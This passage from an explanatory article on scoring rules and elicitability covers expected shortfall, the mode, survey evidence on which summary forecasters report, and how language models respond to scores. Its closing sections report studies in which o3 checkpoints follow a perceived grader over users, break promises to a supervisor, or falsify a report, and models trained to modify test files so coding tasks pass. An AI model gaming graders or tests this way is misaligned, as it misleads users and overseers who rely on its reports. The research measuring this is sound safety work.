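A more important case for banks is *conditional value-at-risk*, also called expected shortfall, which regulators use to measure risk. It is the average outcome in a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent of losses. Gneiting proved that it is not elicitable, and an example with two garages shows why. The first always takes 5 days. The second finishes immediately with probability 3/4 and takes 10 days otherwise. The worst half of cases averages 5 days at either garage. But if a coin toss chooses the garage, a quarter of the worst half are 10-day repairs and the rest are 5-day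 repairs, so the average is 6.25 days.

Fissler and Ziegel proved that conditional value-at-risk is elicitable together with the quantile at which the worst cases begin, provided that the mean is finite and the quantile is unique. This disproved a conjecture by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash that numbers are elicitable together only if they re-encode others that are elicitable separately, as in earlier examples such as the mean and variance.

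Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of suitable scores. For repair times, one of them asks for the threshold $v$ where the worst share $a$ begins and the average $s$ beyond it:

$$S(v,s;y) = (\mathbf{1}\{y \ge v\} - a)(y-v) + e^{-s}(Z_v - s - 1)$$

$$Z_v = v + \frac{\max(y-v,\,0)}{a}$$

The first term is an ordinary quantile score, so its expected value is lowest at the true threshold. For any given $v$, the expected second term is lowest when $s$ equals the mean of $Z_v$. That mean is lowest at the true threshold, where it equals the conditional value-at-risk. The forecaster therefore can't lower the expected total by misreporting one number to improve the score on the other. For the worst half of the repair belief, the best-scoring pair is a threshold of 2 days and an average of 7.6 days.

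A bank's supervisor can test whether the bank's risk estimates are correct without any such score, as Fissler and colleagues point out, but needs one to rank two sets of estimates. In one of their simulations, the regulator's standard method used daily information and was better than a crude bank model that ignored it. The usual tests still tended to accept the bank's model, but a comparison based on the joint score could reveal that it was worse.

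Dearborn and Frongillo proved that, for smooth densities that may have several peaks, no finite list of ordinary elicitable numbers is enough to calculate the mode. "Ordinary" here means that an equation for an expected value can identify the number, as $\mathbb{E}[Y - r] = 0$ identifies the mean. Without some such restriction, a forecaster could encode an entire distribution in the digits of one number. Their proof takes a density with more peaks than there are numbers on the list, then changes the peaks' heights so that every number stays the same but a different peak becomes the tallest. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) lists the same question for single-peaked densities as open.

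### Questions about something the grader never observes

In all these cases, the grader eventually sees the quantity the question asks about. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the grader does not. In the main example, a regulator asks a drug company what fraction of patients a new drug helps. The regulator never observes this fraction, but it can run a few trials of its own and pay the company based on the company's report and the trial results.

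The company's expected payment depends only on the probabilities it gives to the possible trial results. Azrieli and colleagues proved that the regulator can reward truthful reporting of exactly the information that those probabilities determine. For example, one analyst may be certain that the drug helps half of patients, while another thinks it helps either everyone or no one, with equal probability. Both give a single trial a 1/2 chance of success, so no payment based on one trial can distinguish them. With two trials, the first analyst gives two successes a probability of 1/4, while the second gives them 1/2.

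In this example, the regulator can elicit the mean of the company's belief with one trial, and both the mean and the variance with two. No finite number of trials is enough to elicit the median or the mode. Absolute error rewards reporting the median when the grader sees the quantity itself, so this failure has a different cause from those above. The company can report its entire belief, but the regulator lacks the data to check it.

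The amount of data needed depends heavily on the situation. If a factory numbers its tanks consecutively from 1, the serial number of one randomly chosen tank is enough to elicit an analyst's full belief about how many tanks exist. In principle, the regulator can still elicit the same information if coin tosses replace 10 per cent of the drug trial results, although the payments may have to vary more. But if half of the results are reversed at random, the regulator can elicit nothing.

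When a question is about the answerer's own choice, rewarding the report may change the choice. This happened when the Brier score rewarded deliberately giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) identifies questions for which a grader can avoid this problem, including how much the answerer expects to regret the choice.

### What the requester can do

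A plain request such as "give the most likely value" may have no better single-number loss. If none exists, the requester can change the question, ask for more information or accept an approximation.

Changing the question is often the easiest option. "Which whole day is most likely?" has a discrete answer, so exact matching rewards the right reply. But the answer then depends on the unit chosen, because the most likely day may not fall in the most likely week.

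A requester who needs more detail can ask for the full distribution, grade it with a strictly proper scoring rule, and calculate the mode or variance from it. This removes the conflict between instruction and grader, but small errors in the reported distribution can still move the mode a long way when the distribution is nearly flat, as in the repair example.

An approximation may be what the requester actually wanted. If a customer needs a date correct to within a day, they should ask for the date most likely to fall within a day of the true one. A scoring function with a one-day tolerance then rewards the right answer.

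These impossibility results also apply to scores that must work for every belief in a broad class. Squared error still rewards reporting the mode if the requester knows that every relevant belief is symmetric with a single peak.

### Free text

Osband's argument uses only the averaging of penalties, so it also applies when the answer is a sentence. Suppose a grader asks a language model, "Are you certain whether this statement is true?", and scores the reply "certain" or "uncertain" using only the statement's actual truth value. A model that assigns the statement a probability of 1 should reply "certain", and so should one that assigns it a probability of 0. Any score that makes "certain" the better reply in both of these cases also makes it the better reply when the model assigns a probability of one half. The grader can fix this by asking whether the statement is true as well as how confident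 the model is, just as a grader asking for a variance can fix the same problem by also asking for the mean. This example is inferred from forecasting theory, not from experiments on language models.

The theorems about variance and the mode don't apply to most requests for text. "Write a clear summary of this article" is not a request for a feature of the model's beliefs, and no later event shows whether the summary was clear. In principle, a suitable grader exists that would give full marks to exactly those summaries that satisfy the request, but nobody knows how to write it down completely. By contrast, a requester could know exactly that they want the mode of a continuous quantity, but no single-number score rewards reporting it for every belief.

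## What do people report when a forecast request is ambiguous?

Many forecasters never see a scoring function, so they must decide for themselves which point of their probability distribution to report. Economists have asked forecasters how they decide and have also tried to infer it from their forecasts.

### What professional forecasters say

The European Central Bank runs a quarterly survey in which institutions predict inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. Each gives a single number, called a *point forecast*, and a probability distribution. The bank doesn't tell them whether the point forecast should be a mean, median or mode.

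In late 2023 the ECB asked forecasting institutions which measure of their distribution they give as a point forecast. Of those who answered, 46 per cent said the mean, 23 per cent the mode and 20 per cent the median (ECB, 2024). In 2008, 75 per cent had said the mean. Only 41 institutions took part in 2023, so a single reply shifts these shares by at least two percentage points, but the mean's share fell by 29 points.

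Averaging such forecasts mixes answers to different questions. Suppose a panel of mechanics all hold the repair belief (1 day with probability 0.40, 2 days with 0.25 and 10 days with 0.35) and report the mean, mode and median in the ECB's 2023 proportions. Their average answer is about 3 days, which is not the mean, median or mode of their shared belief. Beliefs about inflation are usually less lopsided, so the effect on a real panel should be smaller.

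The choice of summary can even reverse the apparent effect of news. Suppose the mechanics at first assigned probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 to repairs taking 1, 2 and 10 days, then moved to the repair belief after hearing of a parts shortage. Their mean rises from 4.1 to 4.4 days, but their mode falls from 2 days to 1. A researcher who mistook their modes for means would conclude that the shortage had made the mechanics expect faster repairs.

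### Comparing a forecast with the forecaster's own distribution

People may not report what they say they report. Engelberg, Manski and Williams checked this in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects both point forecasts and probability distributions. They compared each forecaster's point forecasts of inflation and economic growth with the same forecaster's stated probabilities.

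The comparison is approximate because forecasters give probabilities for ranges of outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give growth a 20 per cent chance of being between 0 and 1 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of being between 1 and 2, and a 30 per cent chance of being between 2 and 3. The mean could then be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent, and the median anywhere from 1 to 2. A point forecast of 1.5 per cent could be either one, but 2.6 is too high to be the mean or the median.

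Engelberg and colleagues found that most point forecasts were close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution. The exceptions tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode. Uncertainty about which of the three to report can't explain a forecast that is more favourable than all of them. These forecasters may have been reporting some more favourable point of their distribution, or giving a number they did not quite believe.

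A more mundane explanation is that forecasters prepare the two answers differently. In the ECB's survey, respondents said that more than 75 per cent of their probability distributions were based essentially on judgement, compared with 40 per cent of their point forecasts. Most of the other point forecasts came from a statistical model that the forecaster then adjusted. About two-thirds of respondents routinely checked the accuracy of their point forecasts, but only two institutions did so for their distributions. If the American forecasters work in a similar way, some of the gaps that Engelberg and colleagues found may arise because forecasters prepare their distributions more hastily than their point forecasts.

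### Guessing the next draw

In a laboratory experiment described in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, Kröger and Pierrot (2019) showed participants distributions and asked for their best guess of the next random draw, the usual wording in surveys. The positions of the mean, median and mode varied between distributions, so the guesses could show which one participants were reporting.

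Most participants gave a number close to the mean, median or mode, and a majority chose the mode. Almost 60 per cent of the forecasts came from thinking about a numerical value, such as the mean or the mode. Only 5 per cent came from thinking about a percentile, such as the median.

The mode is a sensible reply if "guess the next draw" means "try to be exactly right". In a second experiment, Kröger and Pierrot, in *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions*, tested whether other wordings would move people away from it. They compared four requests:

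| Request | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| A guess of the next draw | Mostly numbers near the mode |
| One guess as close as possible to the next six draws | Still mostly near the mode, but the mean and median more often than for one draw |
| The mean of the next six draws | Answers moved towards the mean |
| The median of the next six draws | Answers moved towards the median |

In theory, the number of draws in the second request should not affect the best answer. If a forecaster adds up the penalties for six draws, the expected total for any answer is six times the expected penalty for one draw, so the same answer is best for both. Participants who changed their answer must therefore have understood the task differently or approached it differently. Perhaps "as close as possible" made them think about the size of their misses, while "guess" made them think about being right.

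Naming the summary in the request worked better, especially for participants with better numerical skills and more experience, who adjusted their answers more precisely. But numerical skill did not predict which point people chose when they were asked only to guess the next draw. This suggests that participants who answered with the mode had a different idea of what a guess should be, and had not simply failed to calculate a mean.

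People may find a forecast hard to produce even when the instruction is clear. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment by Peterson and Miller in which participants given suitable incentives could predict the mode and the median accurately but had trouble with the mean. People told to "report the mean" may therefore get it wrong because they miscalculate, which better wording would not fix.

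A guess near the mode also doesn't prove that the guesser chose to report the mode. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) tested the idea that people answer such questions by recalling a few past cases. In four experiments, participants sometimes guessed values that their other answers showed they knew to be the least probable. A model in which people draw a small sample from memory predicted the data better than one in which they store a summary of the whole distribution.

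Mechanics who each recall one past repair and repeat its length could mislead an observer. If their memories match the repair belief, 40 per cent say 1 day, 35 per cent say 10 and 25 per cent say 2. The most common answer is the mode, 1 day, although nobody has worked out which repair time is most likely. Those who say 2 days would seem to be reporting the median, although they too are only repeating a memory. Kröger and Pierrot's participants had less need of memory because they could see the distribution, but survey respondents usually have to rely on memory.

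People may not fully accept a distribution that an experimenter gives them. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2019), participants bid in an auction against a computer that chose its bid at random from a known range. The experimenters told them that every bid in the range was equally likely, then paid them to report their beliefs about the computer's bid. Most participants reported a distribution with a peak inside the range, and the result held in seven versions of the experiment. A participant whose guess looks wrong under the stated distribution may therefore be answering correctly from a different one that they believe.

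### Why the record does not reveal the loss

Economists often have only a list of past forecasts and their outcomes. Several have used such lists to estimate the loss function that forecasters seemed to be minimising. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2019) argues that this is futile, because many different losses lead to exactly the same forecasts.

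Suppose two mechanics with the same beliefs forecast repair times. One tries to minimise squared error and the other QLIKE, a score used for volatility forecasts. The scores penalise errors differently, but reporting the mean minimises the expected value of both. Both mechanics therefore report the mean of their belief for every repair, including 4.4 days for this one. Their records are identical, so no amount of data could show which score each was trying to minimise.

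The same reasoning should apply to an AI system that answers perfectly by its grader's standard. An observer could learn from its answers that it reports means, but not which of the many suitable losses its developers used. This is an inference from the forecasting result, and a real system's mistakes might reveal something about the loss.

Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate the functional instead. Their method relies on a property of good forecasts. Let $X$ be the forecast, $Y$ the outcome and $W$ anything the forecaster knew when making the forecast. If the forecaster reports the mean and uses the available information well, then

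$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)\,W] = 0$$

With $W = 1$, this says that the errors average zero. With $W$ equal to last quarter's growth, it says that the errors have no systematic relation to last quarter's growth. If they did, the forecaster could have used that relation to make better forecasts. A forecaster who reports the $\tau$-quantile satisfies a different condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{1}\{Y \le X\} - \tau)\,W] = 0$$

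Here the outcome should be at or below the forecast in a share $\tau$ of cases, and nothing the forecaster knew should help predict which cases these will be.

The economist doesn't know $\tau$, but can replace these expected values with averages from the data and find the $\tau$ that brings them closest to zero. Statisticians call this the generalised method of moments. With several versions of $W$, the economist can also test the forecasts. If no single $\tau$ comes close to satisfying all the conditions, they are not good forecasts of any one quantile.

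Quantiles are awkward for rainfall because many days have no rain. Schmidt and colleagues instead use *expectiles*, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The $\tau$-expectile is the best answer under squared error when the grader multiplies the penalty by $\tau$ for answers that are too low and by $1-\tau$ for answers that are too high. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the mean. For the repair belief, the 0.3-expectile is 3 days.

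The result depends on the choice of $W$. In one simulation, the forecaster reported a quantile whose level varied in a wave-like pattern, and the test was applied to a description that wrongly treated the pattern as a straight line. With 1,000 observations, the test rejected that description practically every time if $W$ included the forecast itself. When $W$ included an older outcome instead of the forecast, the test rejected it only 10 per cent of the time, the same rate at which it was designed to reject a *correct* description.

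### Growth forecasts and London rain

Schmidt and colleagues applied the method to the Greenbook, the US Federal Reserve staff's economic forecasts, using predictions of the next quarter's growth for 176 quarters between 1969 and 2012. The forecasts made at the end of the preceding quarter fitted a constant quantile of 0.59, with a standard error of 0.04. This means growth was at or below the forecast somewhat more often than above it.

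No constant quantile fitted the mid-quarter forecasts well, but a quantile that rose with the forecast did. The published estimates put a forecast of zero growth at about the 0.46 quantile and a forecast of 5 per cent growth at about the 0.67 quantile. When the staff predicted a boom, they tended to overestimate growth. The evidence on recessions was inconclusive.

The second example is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' computer model, which experts tune by hand using decades of experience. Schmidt and colleagues compared 2,192 of its daily rainfall forecasts for London with the recorded rain. The forecasts were clearly inconsistent with a constant expectile but consistent with one that rose with the predicted rainfall, from about 0.42 for a forecast of 1 mm to 0.70 for 10 mm. The model thus seemed to exaggerate heavy rain, although no forecaster chose to do so on the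 day. Schmidt and colleagues note that people tune such models towards whatever they regard as the best forecasts, often without defining "best".

Even the functional being reported may remain ambiguous. In one simulation, all beliefs were normal distributions and the forecaster always reported the mean minus a quarter of a standard deviation. That number is both the 0.40-quantile and the 0.35-expectile, so both descriptions are correct and the data can't distinguish between them.

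### Testing for a mean, a median or a mode

Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt looked for the ordinary summaries respondents might have had in mind. Their main data come from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" A person could reasonably answer with a mean, a median or a mode.

An invented example shows how the data can separate the three. Suppose the cost of a repair follows a log-normal distribution, a common model for quantities with a long upper tail, with a median of €400 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Three mechanics know this distribution exactly and report different summaries of it. Over many repairs, their records look like this:

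| Summary reported | Forecast | Average error | Forecast too high | Cost up to €50 below forecast | Cost up to €50 above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | €312 | −€142 | 31% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Median | €400 | −€53 | 50% | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Mean | €453 | €0 | 60% | 9.2% | 7.8% |

Only the mean forecaster has an average error of zero, and only the median forecaster is too high exactly half the time. Only the mode forecaster's near misses are evenly balanced between too high and too low, because the probability density is level at its peak and slopes everywhere else. An economist who checked only the average error would conclude that the mode forecaster is badly biased, even though all three know the same amount about repair costs.

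The tests for the mean and median use the first two properties and the requirement that nothing the forecaster knew should predict the errors. Dimitriadis and colleagues built the mode test on the third property. This test gives little weight to large misses and narrows its definition of a near miss as the amount of data grows. It therefore uses less of the information in each observation, so halving the sampling error takes at least eleven times as much data, compared with four times as much for the mean or median.

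They also tested weighted combinations of the three conditions, since a respondent might report something in between, and kept every combination that was compatible with the data. This procedure remains valid when the three summaries coincide, in which case every combination should pass.

The New York data contained nearly 4,000 responses. Dimitriadis and colleagues could reject that these were good forecasts of the mean or the median, but not that they were good forecasts of the mode. Among combinations of the three, only those very close to the mode passed. The Greenbook forecasts, by contrast, passed as forecasts of the mean but failed as forecasts of the median and the mode. This makes sense if the staff relied on econometric models, which usually forecast the mean.

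The Greenbook result can be consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' estimate of a quantile above the median, because a mean can also be above the median. In the table, for example, the mean repair cost is at the 0.60-quantile. The same forecasts could be both means and 0.59-quantiles if the staff's beliefs had a longer upper tail.

Economists have long used the current exchange rate as a simple forecast of the future rate. It is a useful check on these tests because no forecaster's intention is involved. For the yen and the Australian dollar against the euro, this forecast passed the test for a mean forecast but failed the tests for a median and a mode. For the US dollar against the euro, it passed all three. Passing the mode test is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster meant to report the mode, unless the forecasts also fail the other two tests.

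### Bias or an answer to another question

The New York respondents did fail the other tests, and a conventional analysis would have treated their answers as means and found a bias. Dimitriadis and colleagues favour the reading that the respondents correctly reported their most likely earnings, and that the analyst would be wrong to treat those answers as means. Kröger and Pierrot's experiments support this reading, since a majority of their participants also chose the mode when asked for a guess.

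The mode test may be too weak to catch bad forecasts. It has little power against forecasts in the far tail, where the density is almost flat and the few outcomes near the forecast fall about equally above and below it. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that forecasts of a central value rarely fall there, and in their simulations the test detected several kinds of bad forecast well. It also rejected the mode for the Greenbook, even though that quarterly series has far fewer observations than the New York survey. A pass is still weaker evidence than a rejection.

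The overall result also hides differences between respondents, so "they were reporting the mode" does not describe everyone in the survey well. When Dimitriadis and colleagues allowed for these differences, they found no measure of the centre that could explain the forecasts of younger people with below-median incomes, while many measures could explain those of people with high incomes. The younger group may have misjudged their earnings, or they may have reported something outside the range of summaries tested.

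A more basic problem is that these tests assume forecasters' beliefs are accurate, given what they know. Suppose growth comes in at or below the forecast 59 per cent of the time. The forecaster may have an accurate belief and report its 0.59-quantile, or may report the median of a belief that is too optimistic. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases. Engelberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each forecast with the forecaster's stated distribution, but they had to trust that distribution.

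An economist can also excuse too much, because any forecast of a continuous quantity, however foolish, is some quantile of the correct distribution, provided it falls within the range of possible outcomes. If the quantile can change freely from one forecast to the next, no record can count as irrational. Schmidt and colleagues limit this by letting the quantile change only according to a simple formula. Even so, the formula that makes the mid-quarter Greenbook forecasts look rational describes a habit of overstating booms, which many people would call a bias. The claim that a forecaster answered a different question is more convincing when there is a plausible reason to ask that question, as there is with "what is most likely?"

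For the New York respondents, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that they overlooked unlikely events. One worker may know that there is a 5 per cent chance of losing their job and still report their current salary because it is the most likely outcome. Another may report the same salary because they have never considered losing the job. Both answers are consistent with forecasting the mode but not the mean, though only the first worker has an accurate belief. An interviewer could tell them apart by asking each how likely they are to lose their job.

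## Do language models answer the instruction or the score they expect?

A language model may report the most likely value because the software that turns its probabilities into text picks that value automatically, a reason that doesn't apply to people.

A model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a *decoding* procedure chooses one. The simplest, *greedy decoding*, always takes the most probable token. Suppose a model gives the answers "1", "2" and "10" the same probabilities as the repair belief, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Greedy decoding produces "1", the mode, even if the user needed the mean of 4.4 days.

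Greedy decoding only approximates the mode, because it never compares complete answers. For example, a model that writes one digit at a time might give 9 days a probability of 0.40, 10 days 0.25, 11 days 0.20 and 12 days 0.15. The first digit is "1" with probability 0.60, so greedy decoding picks "1" and ends at 10, although 9 is the most likely answer.

This problem arises when the model assigns each answer the same probability as the corresponding outcome, as it should if it has learned to predict recorded repair times. A model that understands the request "report the mean" can instead calculate 4.4 and give that answer nearly all the probability, so greedy decoding returns the mean.

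### Choosing the summary after the model has answered

Many systems choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which makes the answer a random draw from the belief. If $X$ is that draw and $Y$ is the outcome, the expected squared error is twice the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_F(Y)$$

For the repair belief this is 34.08, worse than always answering with the mode (28.6) and twice as bad as answering with the mean (17.04).

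Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024). The user draws several answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the model and finds the number with the lowest average penalty against them:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x, y_i)$$

This is the best-scoring answer from before, computed from samples instead of the full belief. It is the average of the samples under squared error and their median under absolute error. Lukasik and colleagues found that such answers scored better than ordinary decoding across several datasets and models. A few samples can be enough, since averaging ten draws from the repair belief gives an expected squared error of 18.7, close to the minimum of 17.04.

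*Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) studied models that learn to write numerical predictions as strings of digits. On standard prediction tasks, these models performed about as well as conventional models that output a single number. They also provide a distribution, from which the user can take a mean, median or mode.

In both approaches, an engineer can match the answer to the scoring function without telling the model what that function is. The engineer faces the same choice when a language model acts as a judge and its probabilities over marks have to be converted into a single mark. An unsuitable answer may therefore come from a decoding setting, even if the model neither misunderstood the task nor gamed the score.

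### Naming the score in the prompt

A user can also tell the model how its answer will be scored. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this with medical diagnoses. They described patients from datasets on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, and asked for the probability that each patient had a condition. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort on 200 cases per dataset, repeating each case five times.

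One version of the prompt announced that squared error would determine the score, and another announced absolute error. Both still asked for the model's "best probability estimate". Squared error is the Brier score here, so it rewards an honest probability. Absolute error does not. If the model believes the patient has the condition with probability $q$ and states $p$, its expected penalty is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q)$$

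The expected penalty is a straight line in $p$, so its lowest point is at one end. The best answer is 1 when $q$ is above one half and 0 when it is below. A model that assigns a probability of 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it outputs 0.7, but only 0.30 if it outputs 1. This happens because the median minimises expected absolute error, and the median of a yes-or-no outcome is whichever answer is more likely.

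In the absolute-error prompt, the score therefore conflicts with a clear instruction. A model that follows the instruction should barely change its answers, while one that follows the score should move them to 0 or 1. The table shows how far answers moved from those given to the standard prompt, averaged over the four datasets. The first column of numbers shows how much answers varied when Yamin and colleagues repeated the standard prompt. All figures are in percentage points.

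| Model | Variation between repeats | Told squared error | Told absolute error | Told to use Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

Yamin and colleagues concluded that for every model except Llama, naming a score changed answers about as much as asking again. This comparison may miss a small effect, because the changes are differences between averages of five answers, and averaging removes some of the noise. If the two prompts are equally noisy, chance alone should produce a difference of about 0.63 times the variation between repeats, or roughly 6 to 7 points. GPT-5 with high reasoning is close to that level, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek R1 are somewhat above it.

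Even so, these movements look too small to reflect a wholesale switch to extreme answers. If a model's honest probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving each to the nearer end would produce a difference of about 29 points on the same measure. The difference would be smaller if the model's answers were already close to 0 or 1.

Llama's answers changed a lot, but by almost exactly the same amount under both scores. Squared error doesn't reward departing from an honest probability, so Llama was most likely reacting to the extra text in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues reported how large the changes were but not their direction. Counting how many answers were 0 or 1 would be a more direct test.

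In a separate conversation, Yamin and colleagues also asked each model to make a diagnosis or decline to make one. These decisions can show whether the stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition. If it does, the true condition should not help predict the decision once the probability is known. But if a model states 30 per cent for many patients and diagnoses the disease more often in those who have it, its decisions use information that its stated probabilities leave out.

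One version of this test found such information in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The amount was often small, and adding the true condition improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1 per cent in some combinations and by 23 per cent in the worst. A model's stated probability is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to the belief behind its actions, which makes its best-scoring answer harder to calculate.

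### Telling the model what its answer is for

Users often mention a purpose without naming a score. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, tested whether mentioning a purpose affects a measurement that should not depend on it. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of companies' calls with investors and asked it to rate each firm's business sentiment for a given month from −1 to 1. A second prompt differed only in one sentence, which said that the rating would later help predict the firm's stock return for that month.

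The firms were members of the S&P 500 between January 2022 and December 2024. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, so it could have learned what happened to the firms before then but not afterward. If being told the purpose helped the model read transcripts better, the benefit should continue after October 2023, but if it led the model to use outcomes from its training data, the benefit should disappear.

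Cao and colleagues ranked the firms by sentiment each month and compared the returns of the top and bottom fifths. Before the cutoff, the difference was 1.07 percentage points a month with the ordinary prompt and 1.55 with the prompt that disclosed the purpose. After the cutoff, the two figures were almost identical, at 2.24 and 2.27. In a regression, the coefficient measuring the extra predictive power of the purpose-disclosed scores was 0.68 before the cutoff and zero after it.

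They found a similar result when the model rated competitive pressure and the disclosed purpose was to predict earnings. They also repeated the stock-return analysis with Google's Gemini 2.5, which has a later training cutoff, and the advantage again disappeared after that cutoff.

The reasoning of a later model, GPT-5, shows how hindsight can enter a rating. Cao and colleagues asked it to rate First Republic Bank, which failed on 1 May 2023, for April of that year. When told the purpose, GPT-5 mentioned the coming failure in its reasoning and gave a score of −0.55. Without the purpose, it relied on the cautious optimism in the transcript and gave 0.3. This single example fits the wider pattern.

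Cao and colleagues replaced the explicit statement of purpose with a short exchange before the ordinary prompt, in which the user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns. The pre-cutoff advantage was as large as when they stated the purpose outright. In another test, they stated the purpose but told the model to audit its reasoning and penalise any use of hindsight. The advantage fell by about 45 per cent, and the remaining effect was only weakly significant.

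Given the cutoff comparison, the advantage most plausibly comes from remembered outcomes, but only 15 months of data fell after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff, and the difference between the two periods was barely significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.046$). The published results also measure how well the scores predict returns, so they do not show how much a typical rating changed.

It is also unclear whether the model was disobeying the request. The prompt asked for sentiment during a month after the call, which invites some speculation about what happened next. A user who adds that the score will be used to predict returns might seem to want a predictive score. Alternatively, any mention of stock returns may have made the model more likely to recall them. Cao and colleagues argue that the responsibility lies with researchers, who should keep the purpose out of the prompt when they want a neutral measurement.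 This advice is sensible under any of these explanations.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A cleaner test would give the grader and the user opposite preferences and see whose the model follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

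*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training reasons about the conflict and answers "4".

Such prompts can't measure this reliably, because a model may recognise them as tests. In one case that Højmark and colleagues describe, a model appeared loyal to the user but chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

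They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Each set of about 4,600 documents described what one party preferred. The documents did not describe how AI models behaved, so that the model could not simply copy behaviour it had read about.

Describing only the grader's preference would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite stories:

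1. One copy learned that the grader preferred a style $f$ and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the alternative.
2. The other copy learned the reverse.
3. Both copies completed the same tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used style $f$.

Write $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the other party, $\neg f$ for the alternative style and $R$ for the share of answers that use style $f$. The measure is

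$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model's behaviour followed the grader more than it followed the other party. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks around text in a program, so that little else would lead the model to use one over another.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. These versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others.

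They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
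|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded completion therefore changed little, while documents describing one that rewarded honesty almost eliminated the broken promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a much larger gap late in training.

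The method also detected models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that modified test files to pass coding tasks. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that the training had made the models more responsive to graders in general.

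To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified all three. But on the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training, noting that the original model already favoured the grader and that training did move the gap towards users. Even so, the result makes changes in the gap easier to trust than its absolute size.

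A small gap may mean that a model is not disposed to satisfy the grader, or only that it failed to recall the documents during the task. Training on the documents may also change more than the intended belief. Differences in how convincingly the documents describe each party could bias a single measurement, though they are less likely to explain a change between versions trained on the same documents. The trend across training comes from only one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short.

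### Telling score-following from misreading

If a model answers "1" when asked for the expected repair time, there are at least three possible explanations. Each predicts a different response to a change in the experiment.

| Possible reason for answering "1" | Change that should alter the answer |
|---|---|
| Decoding selects the likeliest text | Average several sampled answers |
| The model takes "expected" to mean "most likely" | Define "expected" as the mean and leave the grader alone |
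| The model believes that the grader accepts only exact matches | Change that belief and leave the instruction alone |

The experiments can distinguish these explanations, unlike the model's answer alone. Averaging samples would not help a model that had already settled on the mode, because nearly all of them would be "1". A clearer definition should help a model that misread the request, but not one that prioritizes the score over the request. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which ran all three tests on the same question.

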